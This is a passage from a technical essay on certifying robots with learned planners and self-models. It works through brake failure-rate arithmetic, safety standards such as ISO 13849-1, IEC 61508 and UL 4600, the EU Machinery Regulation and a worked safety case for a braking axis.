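The same problem affects p in the failure-rate formula. A team might find that its fallback fails in 1% of tests on a healthy axis, but the fallback has to work after a drift. If one detected drift in ten also disables the fallback, for example because both depend on the worn brake, p rises from 1% to 10.9% and the dangerous failure rate rises to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The team should therefore test the fallback with each fault meant to trigger it.

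Under ISO 13849-1, designers earn points for measures against common-cause failures, such as physical separation, different technologies and protection against contamination. The more demanding designs need at least 65 points out of 100. The score is based on a checklist of good practice and doesn't measure β, so a design could pass even if both controllers used the same outdated self-model.

### Three million hours without a failure

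If a team measured the failure rate directly instead of calculating it, the rule of three would require 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to support a claim of at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is 342 years for a single axis, or one year for 342 axes. At one stop a minute, it is 180 million stops. The 300 successful stops in the earlier example support a limit of only 1% per stop, or 0.6 failures per hour at that rate.

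Testing many machines at once shortens the wait, but the combined hours are not equivalent to the same number of hours on one machine. Running 342 new axes for a year gives no data on five-year-old brakes. The axes may also share a software error that appears only in an unusual situation, in which case their hours are not independent. And if the self-model keeps learning, the software at the end of the year differs from the software at the start.

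### Limits outside the learned model

Engineers usually avoid having to prove such a rate for a learned component. They let the learned model plan the movements and give the safety function to separate, certified hardware that limits speed, force or distance. On the axis, a safety controller with its own position and speed sensors could apply a second brake whenever the remaining distance d violates

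d ≥ 0.2v + v²/2

This is the switching rule from the Simplex design, with a total delay of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 1 m/s². Suppose the sensors fail dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ times and the second brake 2 × 10⁻⁷ times. Any one of these failures disables the function, so the rates add to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within level d. The carriage can cross its limit only when this function has failed. If a mechanic repairs the function after each failure, crossings cannot be more frequent than failures, however bad the planner's commands are.

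The drift monitor then needs no certified coverage, but it is still useful because it can signal that maintenance is needed before the second brake has to engage.

The choice of brake matters for the calculation. ISO 13849-1 rates wearing parts by B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of them have failed dangerously:

average time to dangerous failure = B10D / (0.1 × operations per hour)

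If B10D is 2 million and the everyday brake works once a minute, its mean time to dangerous failure is about 333,000 hours, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. That brake alone would put the safety function outside level d. A second brake that works only in emergencies and in one test a day wears far more slowly, though it can still rust or collect oil. The standard also limits how long a wearing part may stay in service. The everyday brake would reach that limit, 2 million operations, after 3.8 years.

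### What still depends on a body model

The safety controller has no learned self-model, but it does assume a deceleration of 1 m/s². Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, works through a similar check for a warehouse robot. The robot moves at 1.2 m/s with a delay of 0.25 s, a braking deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m:

stopping distance = 1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

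If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m that the sensors can confirm as clear, the check should reject the command however confident the planner is. The head of the company STATE16, Or, argues that a model's confidence does not make an action safe. But if wear halves the braking deceleration, the check will underestimate the distance the robot needs, giving 0.95 m instead of 1.4 m.

Distance limits around people depend on the same figure. Suppose a person walks towards the carriage at 1.6 m/s while it moves towards them at 1 m/s. With a delay of 0.2 s and a good brake, the carriage stops after 0.7 s. In that time the person covers 1.12 m and the carriage 0.45 m, so the sensors have to trigger the stop while the two are at least 1.57 m apart. With the half-worn brake, this distance rises to 2.62 m.

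Force limits can depend on a body model even more directly. Some arms have no force sensor at the point of contact and estimate the force from joint torques and the known weight of the arm. If the force limit is 100 N, an arm carrying the unrecorded 2 kg tool from the earlier example could press down on a hand with 120 N before it stops.

For these machines, a few conservative numbers replace the learned model, and engineers can test each one. A humanoid is harder because it also has to keep its balance. In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, Brandt points out that such a robot may have to meet level e, depending on the surroundings, although its reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its many parts. Brandt has a commercial interest in the comparison because he is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells robot arms, but his arithmetic is sound. If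 each joint has a 99.9% chance of getting through a shift without a fault, all 29 joints of a Unitree G1 do so in 97% of shifts.

### What the technical standards ask

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation. Its requirements apply to safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits, regardless of what software plans the robot's movements. A learned planner therefore fits easily within the standard as long as it is not part of those functions.

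IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, treats random hardware failures, which have a rate, separately from systematic faults such as programming errors, which do not. To control systematic faults, developers write detailed requirements, trace each one to the code, and review and test the result. Reviewers cannot trace a requirement such as "stop within 0.25 m" in a neural network, because no line of code implements it. The 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction at safety integrity level 2 and above. For functions in frequent use, safety integrity level 2 covers the same range of failure rates as performance level d.

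ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a later technical report, distinguishes three uses of AI in safety engineering. The first is AI inside a safety function, which would include a network that decides when to apply the axis's second brake. The second is AI that controls equipment protected by a conventional safety function, as with the learned planner and its certified distance limit. The third is AI as a design tool, which would include a program that searches for dangerous test cases. The testing company Nemko notes that the report offers guidance without mandatory requirements.

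Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply the requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers the same three uses and includes specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements in May 2024. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles. Its principal author was Koopman, who analysed the Cruise collision. The standard allows any technology and sets no numerical target, but the manufacturer has to present a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe and keep checking that argument once the product is in service. A learned component can therefore pass without traceable code, but the assessor has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

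### The European Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It puts safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" into its strictest category, along with machines that have such systems built in. Manufacturers cannot certify these systems themselves, because an independent notified body has to assess every product in this category, as the Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirms in its draft minutes.

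The rule applies only to machine learning that performs a safety function. It should therefore not cover a learned planner constrained by a certified distance limit, but it could cover a learned monitor that decides when to brake for a person. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions.

#### Does a frozen network evolve?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", which in ordinary language suggests a system that keeps changing in service. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that the phrase also covers networks that were trained before delivery and then frozen, because their behaviour still results from learning. The law firm Gowling WLG reads it just as broadly in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) and expects any machine learning in a safety function to need outside certification. Both firms sell advice or testing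 to manufacturers, and neither reading binds a court.

The Commission's official guide might settle the question, although it will not be legally binding either. By November 2026 its editors had not fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Until they do, a manufacturer that uses a frozen network in a safety function would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body.

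#### Rules for wear and relearning

Several of the Regulation's requirements are directly relevant to drift. The instructions must state which inspections are needed for safety and, where appropriate, which parts wear and when to replace them. Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions. A daily test of the second brake with a fixed replacement limit would fit both requirements.

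The manufacturer of a machine that learns must fix the limits of the machine's safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. On the axis, the planner could presumably lower its own estimate of the deceleration from 2 to 1.5 m/s², but it could not raise the safety controller's assumed minimum from 1 to 1.4 m/s² after a few good stops, because that would let the carriage brake later.

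Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems in such machines must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data available for a year. Records of safety software versions must remain available for five years.

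A relearned model may also raise the question of whether the axis is legally a new machine. According to the European Union's recitals, whoever makes a "substantial modification" must carry out a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to describe in advance how far the self-model may change and which checks it must pass. They already have to include such intended changes in the original risk assessment.

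Most of the experiments described so far would not have to meet these rules, because the Regulation exempts machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories.

#### The link to the AI Act

In July 2026, the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It removes machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk rules apply directly to products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the aim was to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

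The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves workers without equivalent AI rules in the meantime. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake. There is a gap in duties such as data governance, but the Machinery Regulation already requires outside assessment of self-evolving safety components. Under the Omnibus, the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products take effect on 2 August 2028, so workers lose protection relative to that timetable only if the Commission is late or transfers weaker rules.

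Manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards in the meantime, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) counts only one, on quality management. Such a standard can help a company organise its testing, but it cannot set how many brake faults a monitor has to detect.

### A safety case for the braking axis

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contains claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. The main claim for the axis could be that the carriage crosses its limit less than once in a million hours on a level rail, at speeds up to 1 m/s and with loads up to 20 kg.

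The argument is that the safety controller applies the second brake early enough in every permitted situation, whatever the planner does. This depends on several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence before service | Field measurement that would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The second brake alone delivers at least 1 m/s² | Tests with the heaviest load and a hot brake | Any result below 1 m/s² under these conditions |
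| It takes hold within 0.2 s | Timing tests under full computer load | One delay of more than 0.2 s |
| The carriage stays within 1 m/s | Tests of an independent speed limiter | One confirmed speed above 1 m/s |
| Loads stay within 20 kg | A scale at the loading point | One heavier load on the carriage |
| The two brakes have no common cause of failure that matters | Separate power supplies, different brake types, inspection of the rail | Both brakes weaken after the same event |
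| The safety function fails less than 10⁻⁶ times per hour | Component data and the fault tree | More failures in the fleet than this rate can explain |

None of these claims requires an accurate learned model. If the planner's prediction error doubles, the axis may brake abruptly or stop too often, but the safety argument still holds. A single test in which the second brake delivers only 0.9 m/s² invalidates the argument, even if the carriage has never come close to the limit. The axis should then stay out of service until a mechanic restores the brake or the engineers prove that a slower operating speed is safe.

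UL 4600 calls such measurements safety performance indicators. Each one has a threshold tied to a claim, so a breach shows which part of the argument has failed. Waiting for a breach is risky, so the owner could replace the second brake when its deceleration falls to 1.2 m/s², while the claim is still true.

Failure rates need a statistical threshold for deciding when observed failures should prompt a review. Suppose an owner who relies on the original estimate of one hazardous drift per 1,000 hours finds four in the first 1,000. If the estimate were right, four or more would occur about 2% of the time, which is a good reason to recalculate the dangerous failure rate. For a fleet-wide claim of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, even one failure in the first 10,000 hours should prompt an investigation, because the chance of seeing one would be about 1% if the claim were right.

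The logs have to contain enough to check the claims. For every decision to allow or block an action, Or proposes recording the proposed command, the estimated state, the active limits, the supporting evidence and any fallback. An investigator could then tell whether an overshoot on the axis came from a late command, a wrong position estimate or a weak brake. If the log contains only "stop successful", a brake could lose half its force without leaving any record.

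### Can anyone certify a learned component?

Supporters of certification can point out that the Machinery Regulation already requires notified bodies to assess learned safety components, which would make little sense if none could ever pass. A safety case can also limit how much it relies on the learned part. Suppose a learned monitor has to detect only 90% of hazardous drifts, and an independent conventional system catches 99% of the rest. With a reliable fallback and one hazardous drift per 1,000 hours, the rate of undetected hazardous drifts is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, right at the limit for level d. Supporting a claim of 90% coverage takes about 30 representative faults without a miss, compared with 3,000 for 99.9%.

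Sceptics reply that the main difficulty is getting a "representative" sample, since nobody can sample faults that have never occurred. They can also argue that notified bodies have no finished standard with pass criteria for learned safety functions. Each body may have to develop its own criteria, and two bodies might judge the same network differently. Brandt calls the rules for balancing robots fragmented, which ISO 25785-1 may partly fix.

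Much of the disagreement disappears once the certificate's scope is clear. Engineers can already make a conventional safety case for the braking axis with a learned planner, because the case depends on a brake, a few sensors and a rule that anyone can check. They cannot yet make one for a learned monitor that must provide 99.9% coverage by itself. The sceptics' argument is strongest for a humanoid with a learned balance controller, because no separate brake can hold it upright if the controller's model of its legs is wrong.
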